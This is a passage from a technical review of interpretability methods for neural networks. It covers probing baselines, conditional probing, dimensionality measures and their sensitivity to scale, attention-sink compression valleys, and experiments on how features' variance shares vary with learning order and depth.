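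But standardising also enlarges coordinates that hold only noise, so one that varies by a thousandth of a unit ends up on the same scale as one that carries the feature. The penalty then does much less to keep the probe from relying on the noisy coordinates. With hundreds of them and few examples, the probe can fit its training labels by chance and do worse on new data.

Standardising does not help much when a small feature shares its coordinates with a large one. Suppose the two coordinates are 3c + 0.3s and 3c − 0.3s, where c is colour and s is shape, each +1 or −1. Both coordinates have a standard deviation of about 3, nearly all of it due to colour. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks shape too, and the ridge probe's R² for shape falls from 0.87 to 0.30. A better safeguard is to choose the penalty separately for each layer using held-out examples. In the noiseless case, a penalty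 of 0.0001 raises the score at a = 0.1 from 0.17 to above 0.99. Scale distorts measures of variance even more directly, because they use no labels that could correct for it.

### Untrained networks

Some of what a probe finds in a trained network would also be there if the network were untrained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In the paper's AI example, a simple probe on the layers of a BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance, because random weights scramble the words without erasing them. The paper therefore proposes comparing each result with what the same method finds in a randomised network, rather than with chance. For probing, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made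 many of the remaining effects much smaller.

A probe can score higher on an untrained layer than on the embeddings below it. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. A probe for part-of-speech labels scored 91.3% on the embeddings, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first layer of the trained model. About two thirds of the rise therefore required no training above the embeddings, because even random weights mix in information from neighbouring words.

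The two random layers had identical description lengths on this task, but the trained ones differed, so the change from the first contextual layer to the second reflects training. In Alain and Bengio's untrained digit classifier, by contrast, probes kept improving across the layers. The shape of the untrained curve varies with the architecture, so a researcher has to measure it each time.

### Surface cues

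A probe can also succeed by detecting a simpler feature that correlates with the property, such as vocabulary or length. *Represented but misread* (2026) probes every layer of language models for information about a text's authorship and compares the results with those of four simpler classifiers. Two use short sequences of characters or words, one uses 14 statistics such as sentence length and punctuation, and one uses the average input embedding. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires the probe to beat a word-count classifier by at least ten points on one set of closely matched sentence pairs about morality.

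A single threshold for all layers can still mislead, because surface cues may become easier or harder to read with depth. Braun encountered this problem while trying to detect whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. The suspect questions usually differ in wording from new ones, so a probe trained to separate the two sets may detect the wording rather than whether the model has seen the questions.

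Braun measured how much the wording contributes at each layer by splitting the new questions into two groups that differ on the surface and training the same probe to separate them. The model had seen neither group, so the probe's accuracy reflects surface differences alone. In real models, that accuracy varied by up to 29.1 points across the layers. A researcher who subtracted the same baseline at every layer could mistake much of that variation for a change in what the model represents.

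Subtracting the surface curve layer by layer worked well in simulations. In one set with no memorisation, where surface cues became much more readable with depth, the uncorrected test gave false positives 72% of the time and the corrected test 5%. On real models, though, the correction was very noisy. Re-estimating it from different random splits changed the result by more than the chance variation the test allowed for. Including that extra uncertainty raised the study's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Small differences between layers may therefore be impossible to interpret even with a well-chosen baseline.

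### Conditioning on the input layer

Subtracting a baseline score can also hide information that a layer adds. A layer might represent the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "run", and drop it for words like "the", whose part of speech is clear from the word alone. Ambiguous words are fairly rare, so a probe on this layer would score below a probe on the embeddings. The subtraction would give a negative result, even though the layer contains the information that the embeddings lack.

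Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced, gives the probe the baseline as well. Let B be the embedding and R the layer's representation. The first probe reads both, and the second reads B with zeros in place of R:

conditional score = performance(B, R) − performance(B, 0)

The layer's score no longer falls when the layer drops information that the embedding already supplies. For ELMo, this score can be compared with the other measures of how well each contextual layer represents parts of speech.

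| Measure | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-probe accuracy (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Selectivity (Hewitt and Liang) | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Online description length, where shorter is better (Voita and Titov) | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits |
| Usable information, minus that in the embeddings (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Usable information, conditional on the embeddings (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits |

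The last two rows use a different set of texts and only 17 labels, so scores are comparable only within each row. Conditioning on the embeddings halves the first layer's lead, but that layer still scores slightly higher. As Hewitt and Liang had suspected, much of the apparent loss of grammar in the second layer was a loss of easily readable word identity.

The effect was larger in RoBERTa, a twelve-layer relative of BERT. Measured by ordinary subtraction, part-of-speech information decayed in the later layers. After conditioning, the part that the embeddings could not supply remained readable much deeper than researchers had thought. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for grammatical dependencies, but it changed little for named entities and sentiment, so word identity does not explain every layer curve.

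### Testing on shifted data

Another way to expose a shortcut is to test the probe on data where the shortcut no longer works. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) did this with 25 image models. It trained a linear probe at each layer to classify small patches of photographs as part of the main object (the figure) or its surroundings (the ground). It then tested the same probes, without retraining, on copies of the photographs that kept the outlines but replaced the original textures of the object and background with random textures or plain colours.

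On ordinary photographs, probes on the early layers did better than chance. Accuracy rose over the first few layers, peaked around the middle, and in some models dropped later. On the altered images and on artificial shapes, the early-layer probes fell to about chance, apparently because they had relied on cues that merely tend to accompany objects in photographs. Many of the best probes lost little or no accuracy when the textures changed.

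The study also ruled out two simpler explanations. Photographers tend to centre objects, and a baseline that used only a patch's position did fairly well on ordinary photographs, but the trained models beat it by a wide margin. Probes on untrained versions of the models also did much worse than probes on the trained ones. The study is therefore one of the stronger cases for a real change with depth, at least in how easily a linear probe can read the distinction in a form that survives a change of texture.

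A probe can fail on shifted data even when the layer contains the information. The researchers also made images that isolated a single cue, such as whether the figure bulges outwards or has parallel edges. Probes trained on ordinary photographs often did poorly on these images. New probes trained on the images themselves did much better, so the layers did contain the cue, but in a form that the original probes had not learned to detect.

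### Measuring the effect of probe capacity

Spiridonov and colleagues tried to reconstruct each layer's input in nine image networks, and ran two checks on decoder capacity. On some layers, they replaced the linear decoder with more flexible ones with a hidden layer 1, 4 or 16 times as wide as the layer's output. They also trained decoders on shuffled targets, where there is no real relationship to learn, to see how much memorisation could raise the score.

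They had decided in advance that going from the 4-times to the 16-times decoder should change R² by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of cases, and that the score on shuffled targets should stay below 0.1 in at least 90%. Both checks failed, as only 63% of the 60 cases passed the first and 58% the second. The first kind of failure occurred only in bottlenecks, where the input varies in at least as many directions as the layer has outputs. Wider decoders kept recovering more there, so the reported scores are lower bounds.

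Comparisons between encoders changed less when the decoder changed. For each layer, Spiridonov and colleagues fed the same inputs through the trained weights and through random weights of the same shape. In 18 of 20 cases, the weights that preserved more information with the linear decoder also preserved more with the widest one. The gap typically changed by about 0.01, and the researchers treat anything smaller than that as noise from the choice of decoder.

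Across 13 networks, including four more trained on smaller images, the trained weights recovered less of the input than random ones in 10, but the average difference was small, ranging from −0.10 to +0.04. The differences between each layer's weights and random ones therefore explain little of the steep fall in recoverability with depth.

A layer's R² depends on the inputs that reach it. One network, VGG16, had a final-layer R² of 0.98 when trained to distinguish 10 classes and 0.75 when trained to distinguish 100. Replacing the probed layer's weights with random ones left the average difference between the 10-class and 100-class versions almost unchanged, at about 0.12, so the difference came from the earlier layers' outputs.

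The number of directions in which those inputs varied was the most consistent predictor. Four layers of ResNet-50 have identical dimensions but scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The inputs to the layer that scored 0.85 varied in only 3.5 directions per output number, compared with roughly 7 or more for the other three.

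## Studies of variance and dimensionality across layers

The count of directions that Spiridonov and colleagues used is one of several ways to measure how compact a layer is. These measures use only the representations of many inputs, without a probe or labels. Researchers use them to test whether a layer's variance becomes concentrated in fewer directions with depth, but published results differ, sometimes for the same layers of the same model. In the middle of Llama 3 8B, for example, one common measure is near its highest value while another is near its lowest. Much of the disagreement arises because the measures count different things and some are more sensitive to scale than others.

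### Measures of dimension

A layer's first principal component is the direction along which its representations vary most around their average. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The variances along these directions, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the eigenvalues of the layer's covariance matrix, and each direction's share of the total variance is pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλᵢ.

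The simplest measure is the number of components needed to cover some percentage of the variance, such as 90% or 98%. Two others need no cut-off:

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, both measures equal 10. When the nonzero variances are unequal, the participation ratio is lower than the effective rank because it squares the variances, which gives the largest ones more weight.

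Principal components are straight lines, but data can lie on a curved surface. Points spread evenly round a circle vary equally in two directions, so their participation ratio is 2, yet a single number, the angle, locates each point. Their intrinsic dimension is therefore 1. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, estimate intrinsic dimension from each point's distances to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. If the points are evenly spread through a small region of d dimensions, then

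probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds x = x⁻ᵈ

In one dimension, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. In ten dimensions, only about one point in a thousand does. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the dimension d from N points is d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

The estimated dimension depends on how densely the points cover the surface. On a long, thin strip with only a few points, each point's nearest neighbours lie along the length, so the strip looks one-dimensional. With thousands of points, it looks two-dimensional. At very small scales, random noise can make the dimension look higher than it is.

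### What a change of scale does

Multiplying a whole layer by a constant changes none of these measures. Enlarging one feature more than the others can change them enormously.

Suppose a layer codes colour in one coordinate, as +a or −a, and shape in another, as +1 or −1. Colour's variance is a² and shape's is 1, so colour's variance share is

a² / (a² + 1)

When the amplitude a is 1, colour's share of the variance is 50%. When a is 10, the share is 100/101, or 99%, and the participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.02. As with the stretched grid, the layer would appear to collapse onto colour in a plot of the variance, but an unpenalised linear probe could still read both features perfectly.

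The effect is larger with more dimensions. Suppose a layer has 100 perpendicular directions, each with a variance of 1, and the variance of one rises to 900 while the other 99 stay the same. The total variance becomes 999 and the sum of the squared variances becomes 810,099, so the participation ratio falls from 100 to 999²/810,099, or about 1.2.

| Measure | All 100 variances equal to 1 | One variance raised to 900 |
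|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 100 | 1.2 |
| Effective rank | 100 | 2.2 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 90 | 1 |
| Components for 98% of variance | 98 | 81 |
| Directions with over 1/1,000 of the largest variance | 100 | 100 |
| Intrinsic dimension, given unlimited data | 100 | 100 |

A researcher could report that this layer had collapsed to a single direction or that it had not changed, depending on the measure. The fifth measure is no more reliable than the others. If the large variance were 1,100 instead of 900, the other 99 directions would fall below the threshold and the count would drop from 100 to 1.

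### The rise and fall of dimension in image classifiers

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension first rises and then falls across the layers of convolutional image classifiers. Valeriani and colleagues report that it was between 13 and 24 at the output of networks trained on ImageNet. The fall fits the idea that deeper layers consolidate information, but the rise doesn't and needs an explanation, because no layer can add information about the image.

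*Prune and distill* (Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues, 2022) discusses one possibility, that the early layers remove large, irrelevant differences in brightness and contrast. This would be the colour-and-shape example in reverse. Photographs differ a lot in overall brightness, and a change in brightness shifts all the pixels together. If a layer shrinks such a feature's amplitude from 10 to 1 while another feature's amplitude stays at 1, the first feature's share of the variance falls from 99% to 50% and the participation ratio rises from 1.02 to 2. Estimates of intrinsic dimension can rise too, because brightness no longer determines which images are nearest neighbours.

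To test whether networks discard these features, Muratore and colleagues showed 1,500 photographs to VGG-16, an image classifier, and recorded 250 units in each convolutional layer. They estimated how much information each unit's activation carried about the brightness and contrast of its part of the image. In the first layer, the trained network already carried far less information about brightness than an untrained copy, and the amount kept falling with depth. Information about contrast rose until the third convolutional layer, then fell below its level in the untrained copy.

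The brightness result fits the explanation well. The contrast result fits only from the third layer onwards, so the loss of contrast cannot cause the rise in dimension before that. The study also measured information in single units, which is related to a feature's share of the variance but not the same. A single unit, like a single token's vector, is only part of a layer, so its information can rise with depth.

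### Late clusters

Compactness can also mean that images of the same category gather together. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020) measured this with 90,000 ImageNet images from 300 categories. At each layer, they found each image's 30 nearest neighbours and calculated the fraction that shared its category.

In ResNet152, a 152-layer classifier, that fraction was 0.10 at layer 142 and reached 0.72 by the end of the network. Before this jump, the neighbourhoods changed slowly, taking 20 to 30 layers to replace half of an image's neighbours. Other architectures showed the same late jump. Doimo and colleagues compare the jump to nucleation, the sudden formation of ordered clumps in a liquid. They call it hierarchical because clusters for broad groups of categories form before those for single categories.

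In the middle layers, around layer 34, where the intrinsic dimension peaked, the points formed one large cloud with no separate clusters. A few very plain images, such as blobs on a uniform background, lay near its centre and appeared in a large share of the neighbourhoods. The ten most frequent appeared in almost half of the 90,000 neighbourhoods, and the most frequent appeared in 75,663.

This late jump is surprising because Alain and Bengio's probing error for ResNet-50, a shorter network of the same family, fell gradually over many blocks. The two methods can give different results because a linear probe can pick out the directions that matter for the category and ignore the rest, while the distance between two images depends on every direction. In the grid of coloured shapes from the start of this report, the red square is equally far from the red circle and the blue square. In the stretched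 grid, it is 0.6 from the red circle and 6 from the blue square, so the shapes cluster by colour, even though a linear probe could read colour just as well before the stretching.

A late jump in neighbours could therefore occur because category features that were present much earlier grew larger than everything else. The jump is good evidence that the layout of the layer changed, but weak evidence that the category features first formed in the last ten layers.

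### The tunnel effect

In some classifiers, representations become more compact in the later layers without making linear probes much more accurate. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network on small images and put a linear probe on every layer. They defined the start of the "tunnel" as the layer at which the probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. In VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the tunnel started at layer 7 of 19. In ResNet-34, it started at layer 20 of 34 for CIFAR-10 and at layer 29 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

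In VGG-19 and a simpler fully connected network, the number of directions inside the tunnel fell to roughly the number of categories, much as in neural collapse, which a later section explains. The clusters for each category shrank while their centres moved apart. In ResNet-34, the number of directions was higher overall and spiked at layer 29. Adding layers to the fully connected networks lengthened the tunnel but barely changed where it started.

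Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions whose variance exceeds a thousandth of the largest, so a rising threshold could account for part of the fall in their count. As the cluster centres move apart, the largest variance grows and raises the threshold, and a direction can drop out of the count even if its own variance hasn't shrunk.

The transfer results are harder to attribute to the threshold. Masarczyk and colleagues trained new probes on networks already trained on CIFAR-10, this time to recognise ten categories from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, the probes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, and accuracy fell inside the tunnel as the number of directions fell. The features that distinguish the new categories had become harder to extract with a linear probe. This is among the better evidence for consolidation in the sense of compactness, but here consolidation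 made the representation worse for other tasks.

The tunnel contributes to the original task. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset its weights to their values before training, the network's performance dropped badly. The network's own output depends on the layers after layer 7, even though a probe trained directly on layer 7 does not need them.

### A high-dimensional middle in language models

Language models have a high-dimensional phase too. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models with 32 layers and roughly seven billion parameters each, including Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B. Using sets of 10,000 text fragments, each 20 tokens long, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last token's vectors at every layer. Their estimator compares distances to more remote neighbours as well as to the two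 nearest, and they chose a range of distances over which the estimate was stable.

The intrinsic dimension was in the tens at most layers, far below the 4,096 numbers in each vector. In four of the five models, it had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five had a second, usually smaller peak near the end.

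Two controls link the main peak to learning and language. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia the peak grew during training. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the texts, which kept the vocabulary but destroyed the sentences, the dimension stayed low across the layers. A network that spread out any input would have produced a peak on the shuffled text too.

Probes for syntactic and semantic properties did poorly before the peak and fairly well from about the peak onwards. So in these models, such properties become easier to decode as the layers become less compact, which is the opposite of what would be expected if consolidation made layers both more compact and easier to decode.

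In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) extended the work to speech models. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension generally predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories better, with a rank correlation of 0.72 for brain scans across all the models. The relationship did not hold in one of the smaller speech models, where the correlation was −0.14. Linear measures of dimension gave weaker results, so the finding is partly specific to intrinsic dimension.

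Researchers disagree about whether meaning appears at the peak in intrinsic dimension or after it. Valeriani and colleagues studied protein models and models that generate images piece by piece. In the protein models, the intrinsic dimension peaked at 20 to 32, depending on model size, then settled at 5 to 7 for more than half of the network. In the image models, it peaked at 25 to 32 and dropped to about 22. The low-dimensional layers after the peak best grouped related proteins and images of the same category. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, place the first semantic processing in language models at the peak.

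Both findings may be right. Cheng and colleagues looked for the layer where a probe can first read a property, while Valeriani and colleagues looked for the layer where similar inputs become neighbours. As in the image classifiers, a probe can read a property well before similar inputs become neighbours. The two groups also prepared their data differently. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all positions after a normalisation step, while Cheng and colleagues took the last token's activation directly from the residual stream.

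### The compression valley

Skean and colleagues, whose probing results favoured the middle layers, also reported that these layers are highly compressed. For each prompt, they took the vectors of all its tokens and computed an entropy from the shares pᵢ. The exponential of this entropy is an effective rank, but calculated without first subtracting the average vector. In Pythia, the entropy fell sharply towards the middle layers and rose again near the output. It stayed high in BERT, which reads text in both directions, and was fairly flat in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. They suggested that models that predict the next item filter information in their middle layers and keep the most useful part.

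This compression valley covers many of the layers in which Cheng and colleagues found high dimension. The two findings are compatible because the valley appears when comparing tokens within a prompt, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of different texts. But this difference alone doesn't explain why the tokens within a prompt look so compressed.

A single token explains most of the drop in entropy. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured the length of the vector at the first position, which usually holds a marker for the beginning of the text. In the models they studied, this vector suddenly grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers, and the entropy fell at the same layer.

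They also proved that such a token forces the entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Now project every vector onto the direction of the first. The squared projections add up to M + αR, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The leading direction captures at least as much as any other direction, so its share satisfies

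p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. In units of an ordinary token's squared length, M is 10,000 and R is 99. The leading direction then has at least 99% of the total, even if α is zero, no matter how much the other 99 vectors differ in direction.

If 100 perpendicular token vectors have length 1 and one grows to length 30, its squared length becomes 900 and the participation ratio falls from 100 to 1.2. In a left-to-right model, the vector for a fixed starting marker cannot depend on the text that follows it, so the token that produces most of the apparent compression carries no information about the prompt.

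Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by intervening on Llama 3 8B. They removed only what the first layer's feed-forward part adds to the first token. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the first token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others. In some other models, the vector grows in several stages, and they had to remove all of these stages to eliminate the entropy valley.

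They also propose a broader theory, in which the middle layers compress a text's content into a few directions, and this compression makes those layers good for tasks such as classification. The proof and the intervention don't establish this theory, because they concern the whole set of tokens, which one token dominates. They don't show whether the other tokens' vectors become more compact.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also weakens the evidence for a link between compression and quality. It found the same dip in entropy, but near the lowest point the representations depended heavily on which words a text contained and captured its meaning poorly. Texts separated cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise.

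### Outsized coordinates

The first token's vector is long because a few of its coordinates are very large. Researchers call these values "massive activations" and sometimes use "rogue dimensions" for coordinates that dominate a layer's geometry. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), massive activations occupy almost the same coordinates regardless of the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. A sharp drop in a dimension curve can therefore mark the layer where these values first appear.

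Their effect on a measure depends on which tokens the researcher includes. Suppose one coordinate is 300 on the first token of every 100-token prompt and 0 on all the others. Across all tokens, its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 300², or 891, close to the 900 in the earlier example. If the other directions have a variance of about 1, this coordinate alone brings the participation ratio close to 1. If the researcher includes only the last token of each prompt, the coordinate is always 0 and has no effect. A coordinate that is large but constant also has no effect if the researcher subtracts the average, but it can dominate the measure otherwise.

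### Deeper layers that spread out

In some networks, the last layer is less compact than the first. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models*, analysed Frad, a nine-layer network from 2023 that represents molecules by their three-dimensional structure. Across 30,000 small molecules, the first five principal components accounted for 83% of the variance in the first layer and 45% in the last. The reported effective rank rose from 3.1 to 6.2.

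Those two ranks can't be right as printed. In the last layer, the fourth and fifth components together have 9.1% of the variance, so the fifth and every later component can have at most 4.55% each. The remaining 55% must therefore be spread over at least 13 more components. The reported shares imply an effective rank of at least about 15 in the last layer and about 6 in the first. The effective rank still rises with depth, since the leading components clearly lose share.

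Linear probes for chemical groups became less accurate over the same layers. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to molecules with and without the group, fell from 97.4% to 82.9% for amino groups and from 99.9% to 85.8% for ethers. Yan and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers spread information about the whole molecule over more dimensions. They may be right, but the probes tested only for local groups, and effective rank could also have risen because a few features that dominated the first layer shrank.

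A model for tabular data shows a third profile. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-3, a transformer that receives a table of labelled examples and classifies new rows without further training. They ran it on 272 datasets and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance at each of its 24 layers. The count rose quickly in the early layers, stayed high through the middle, and fell near the output.

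Compactness and readability again changed at different depths. On 72 of the datasets, a readout fitted separately to each layer classified 82.2% of rows correctly at layer 2 and 85.6% at layer 23, the last layer. But the gap between the two best-matching categories widened mostly near the output, and it widened more on datasets where the number of components fell more. The representations still contracted in the last layers even for rows whose predicted category had stopped changing by layer 9.

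Gong and colleagues report that the profile holds across different variance cut-offs and after controlling for normalisation and covariance, and that random weights produce a different profile. These checks make a simple effect of scale less likely here than in most of the studies above. The contraction may help to separate the remaining candidates, but a correlation across datasets doesn't show that it causes the separation.

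### Does rising variance mean richer content?

Some researchers draw conclusions from the amount of variance without asking how many directions it occupies. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with image models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's representation as a combination of many units, only a few of which are active for any input. Mao and colleagues trained one for every layer and matched its units to small regions of the brain that responded to the same photographs.

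Mao and colleagues then computed how strongly each matched unit responded to each photograph. The standard deviation of the responses rose with depth in all the models. They concluded that early layers handle similar, basic information, while higher layers handle "more complex and diverse semantic information".

That inference requires the layers to have comparable scales, but the paper doesn't describe controlling for scale in this plot. Mao and colleagues standardised each unit's responses for the comparison with the brain, but their formula for the variance plot multiplies the layer's raw representation by the units' vectors. If one layer's representations were three times as large as another's but otherwise identical, its standard deviations would also be three times as large.

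Scale may also affect how the autoencoders train. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the units' responses, with the same penalty weight at every layer. Multiplying the representations by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100 but the responses by only 10, so the penalty matters less. Autoencoders trained on layers with larger-scale representations could therefore learn units that respond less sparsely.

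Growth in scale is a plausible explanation because each transformer block adds to the residual stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that ordinary tokens' vectors grow sharply in the later layers of language models. Mao and colleagues do not report whether this happens in their image models, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

A simple check would be to divide each layer's representations by their average length, retrain the autoencoders and plot the standard deviations again. Standardising every unit separately wouldn't work, because every standard deviation would then equal 1. Even if the standard deviations still rose, that would be weak evidence of complexity. A unit that outputs 0 for indoor scenes and 10 for outdoor scenes has a standard deviation of 5 when the two are equally common, but it conveys only one bit.

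### Controls for scale

The right normalisation depends on what causes the unequal scale. Dividing each token's vector by its length corrects for an unusually large token. In the example of the 100 perpendicular tokens, it raises the participation ratio from 1.2 back to 100. Standardising each coordinate corrects for an unusually large coordinate but, as with ridge probes, not for a large feature spread over several coordinates. For the earlier pair 3c + 0.3s and 3c − 0.3s, standardising leaves the participation ratio at 1.02.

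Whitening normalises too much for the participation ratio to be informative. It rescales every principal component to the same variance, which removes all effects of scale but also makes the ratio equal the number of components, whatever the network does.

A more informative check is to remove the largest coordinates, or the first token, and recalculate the measure. If a valley disappears, as it did when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first token from growing, the original curve mostly reflected that token. If the valley remains, there is better evidence that the rest of the layer became more compact. The removal has to be the same at every layer, or the choice of what to remove could create a trend.

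Comparing several measures takes little extra work and is often informative. A low participation ratio with a high 98% count, as in the table above, suggests that a few directions have very large variance while many others have a small amount each. A low intrinsic dimension with a high effective rank suggests that the points lie on a curved surface. A small sample can make every layer look compact, because N points can't vary in more than N − 1 directions.

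Untrained copies of a network are as useful a baseline here as they are for probes. Muratore and colleagues found that brightness information declined with depth even in networks with random weights, though more gradually than in trained ones, so only the difference between the two declines reflects training. Shuffled text, which Cheng and colleagues used, helps to distinguish a response to language from a response to the vocabulary.

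Researchers cannot tell from a count of directions, even a well-controlled one, which features those directions represent. To calculate a feature's share of the variance, they have to know its value for every input, which is easiest in networks trained to compute known features.

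## Experiments on networks trained to compute known features

A feature's share of the variance is hard to interpret without knowing what the network does with that feature. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model or a measure of how much each one matters to the output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, avoided this problem by training small networks to compute several features of each input, with a separate output for each feature. They made the features statistically independent, and each feature determined one output. The features still had very different shares of the variance, though the shares should have been similar if variance reflected how much a network relies on a feature. The differences also often changed from one layer to another.

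### An easy feature and a hard one

The simplest experiments used fully connected networks with four hidden layers. Each input was a list of dozens of bits, and the network had to report two features:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy feature was the value of one bit. The hard feature was 1 if an odd number of four other bits were 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any of the four changes the answer, so knowing only three of them doesn't help predict it. The remaining bits were random noise. In the main runs, the easy bit appeared at four input positions so that both features involved the same number of inputs, but the results were similar when it appeared only once.

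Lampinen and colleagues measured each feature's variance share at the penultimate layer, the last one before the outputs. Let φ be the representation of an input and f the value of a feature, both with their averages subtracted. A linear regression finds the weights W that best predict φ from f, and then

variance share = 1 − (average of ‖φ − Wf‖²) / (average of ‖φ‖²)

This reverses a probe by predicting the representation from the feature, so a feature scores high only if it accounts for much of the layer's variance, as colour does on the stretched grid.

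By the end of training, the network computed both features correctly on every new input. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard one only around 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on what these results mean for neuroscience. This roughly tenfold difference in variance corresponds to only about a threefold difference in amplitude.

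That gap is large enough that a common method of analysis, looking only at the top principal components, can miss the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of the layer, the network's output for the easy feature was still perfectly accurate. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. A plot of the top two components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, so a researcher could easily conclude that the network computes nothing else. The hard feature moved one place further down the list of components for each easy feature added.

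To check that the network uses the directions they had found, they predicted the layer's representation with and without a feature, and subtracted the second from the first. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. Large enough changes along the easy feature's direction flipped the easy output for every test input and never altered the hard output. Changes along the hard feature's direction flipped only the hard output, unless they were extremely large. The hard feature took a smaller change to flip, as its smaller variance would suggest.

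The check confirms that a feature with 5% of the variance can fully control an output, but it is weak evidence that the network represents the features separately. Because the step from the penultimate layer to the outputs is linear, moving along the easy feature's direction changes the hard output's score by the difference between its average on inputs with the easy feature and its average on inputs without it. The features are independent, so that difference is close to zero in any network that computes both accurately. The same check at an earlier layer, followed by nonlinear steps, would have been a stricter test.

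### Why some features get more variance

The easy feature may have more variance because the network learns it first. A linear probe can decode it from the penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy even before training. Its variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest. Lampinen and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks fully on one feature before adding the other. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still had more variance.

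Another cause is that a network can represent a hard feature in more ways. Suppose the hard feature is whether an odd number of the four bits are 1, and one unit counts the 1s. The count determines the feature, but its average is 2 both when the count is odd and when it is even. A regression from the hard feature would therefore explain none of this unit's variance, even if the network needs the count to compute the feature.

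To include such intermediate steps, they labelled each input with the exact pattern of its relevant bits (four bits have 16 possible patterns) and calculated how much variance the pattern explains. This works because any function of those bits is a linear function of the pattern labels. When the networks learned both features together, the easy feature's inputs still explained much more variance. When they learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more. Closing the gap therefore required both the pattern labels and the change in training order. Neither is practical for a language model, because researchers don't know all the relevant input patterns and can't choose the order in which the model learns its features.

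*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) also found that early training matters. Networks had a participation ratio of 1.09 after pretraining on a one-dimensional task and 2.93 after pretraining on exclusive-or. These measurements come from the end of pretraining, so they may reflect only the task the networks had just learned. The study's evidence for a lasting effect comes from people, who preferred simple solutions more strongly on a later task if they had started with the one-dimensional task.

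Common features also had larger shares than rare ones. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features, and in each pair one feature was present in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%. They suggest that a network learns common features earlier because it effectively gets more training updates from them. But some of the gap arises because the rarer feature varies less across the inputs. A feature that is 1 in half of the inputs has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while one that is 1 in a tenth of them has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Even if both moved the representation by the same distance, the rare feature would produce only 36% as much variance.

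The format of the answers also affects a feature's share. In transformers that classified English sentences from a small artificial grammar, a noun's identity had a much larger share near the output than its number (singular or plural). A network needs a separate output for each possible noun but only two for number. In other transformers, which produced their answers one after another, the features produced earlier generally had larger shares.

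### The favoured feature changes with depth

These influences all change a feature's share without changing its role, so the share can also differ between layers of the same network. Lampinen and colleagues took measurements at two depths in both transformers and image classifiers. The transformers had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which produces the answers. In the image classifiers, they measured the final pooling layer, which averages over positions in the image, and the later penultimate layer.

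| Network and task | Last encoder layer or pooling layer | Penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|
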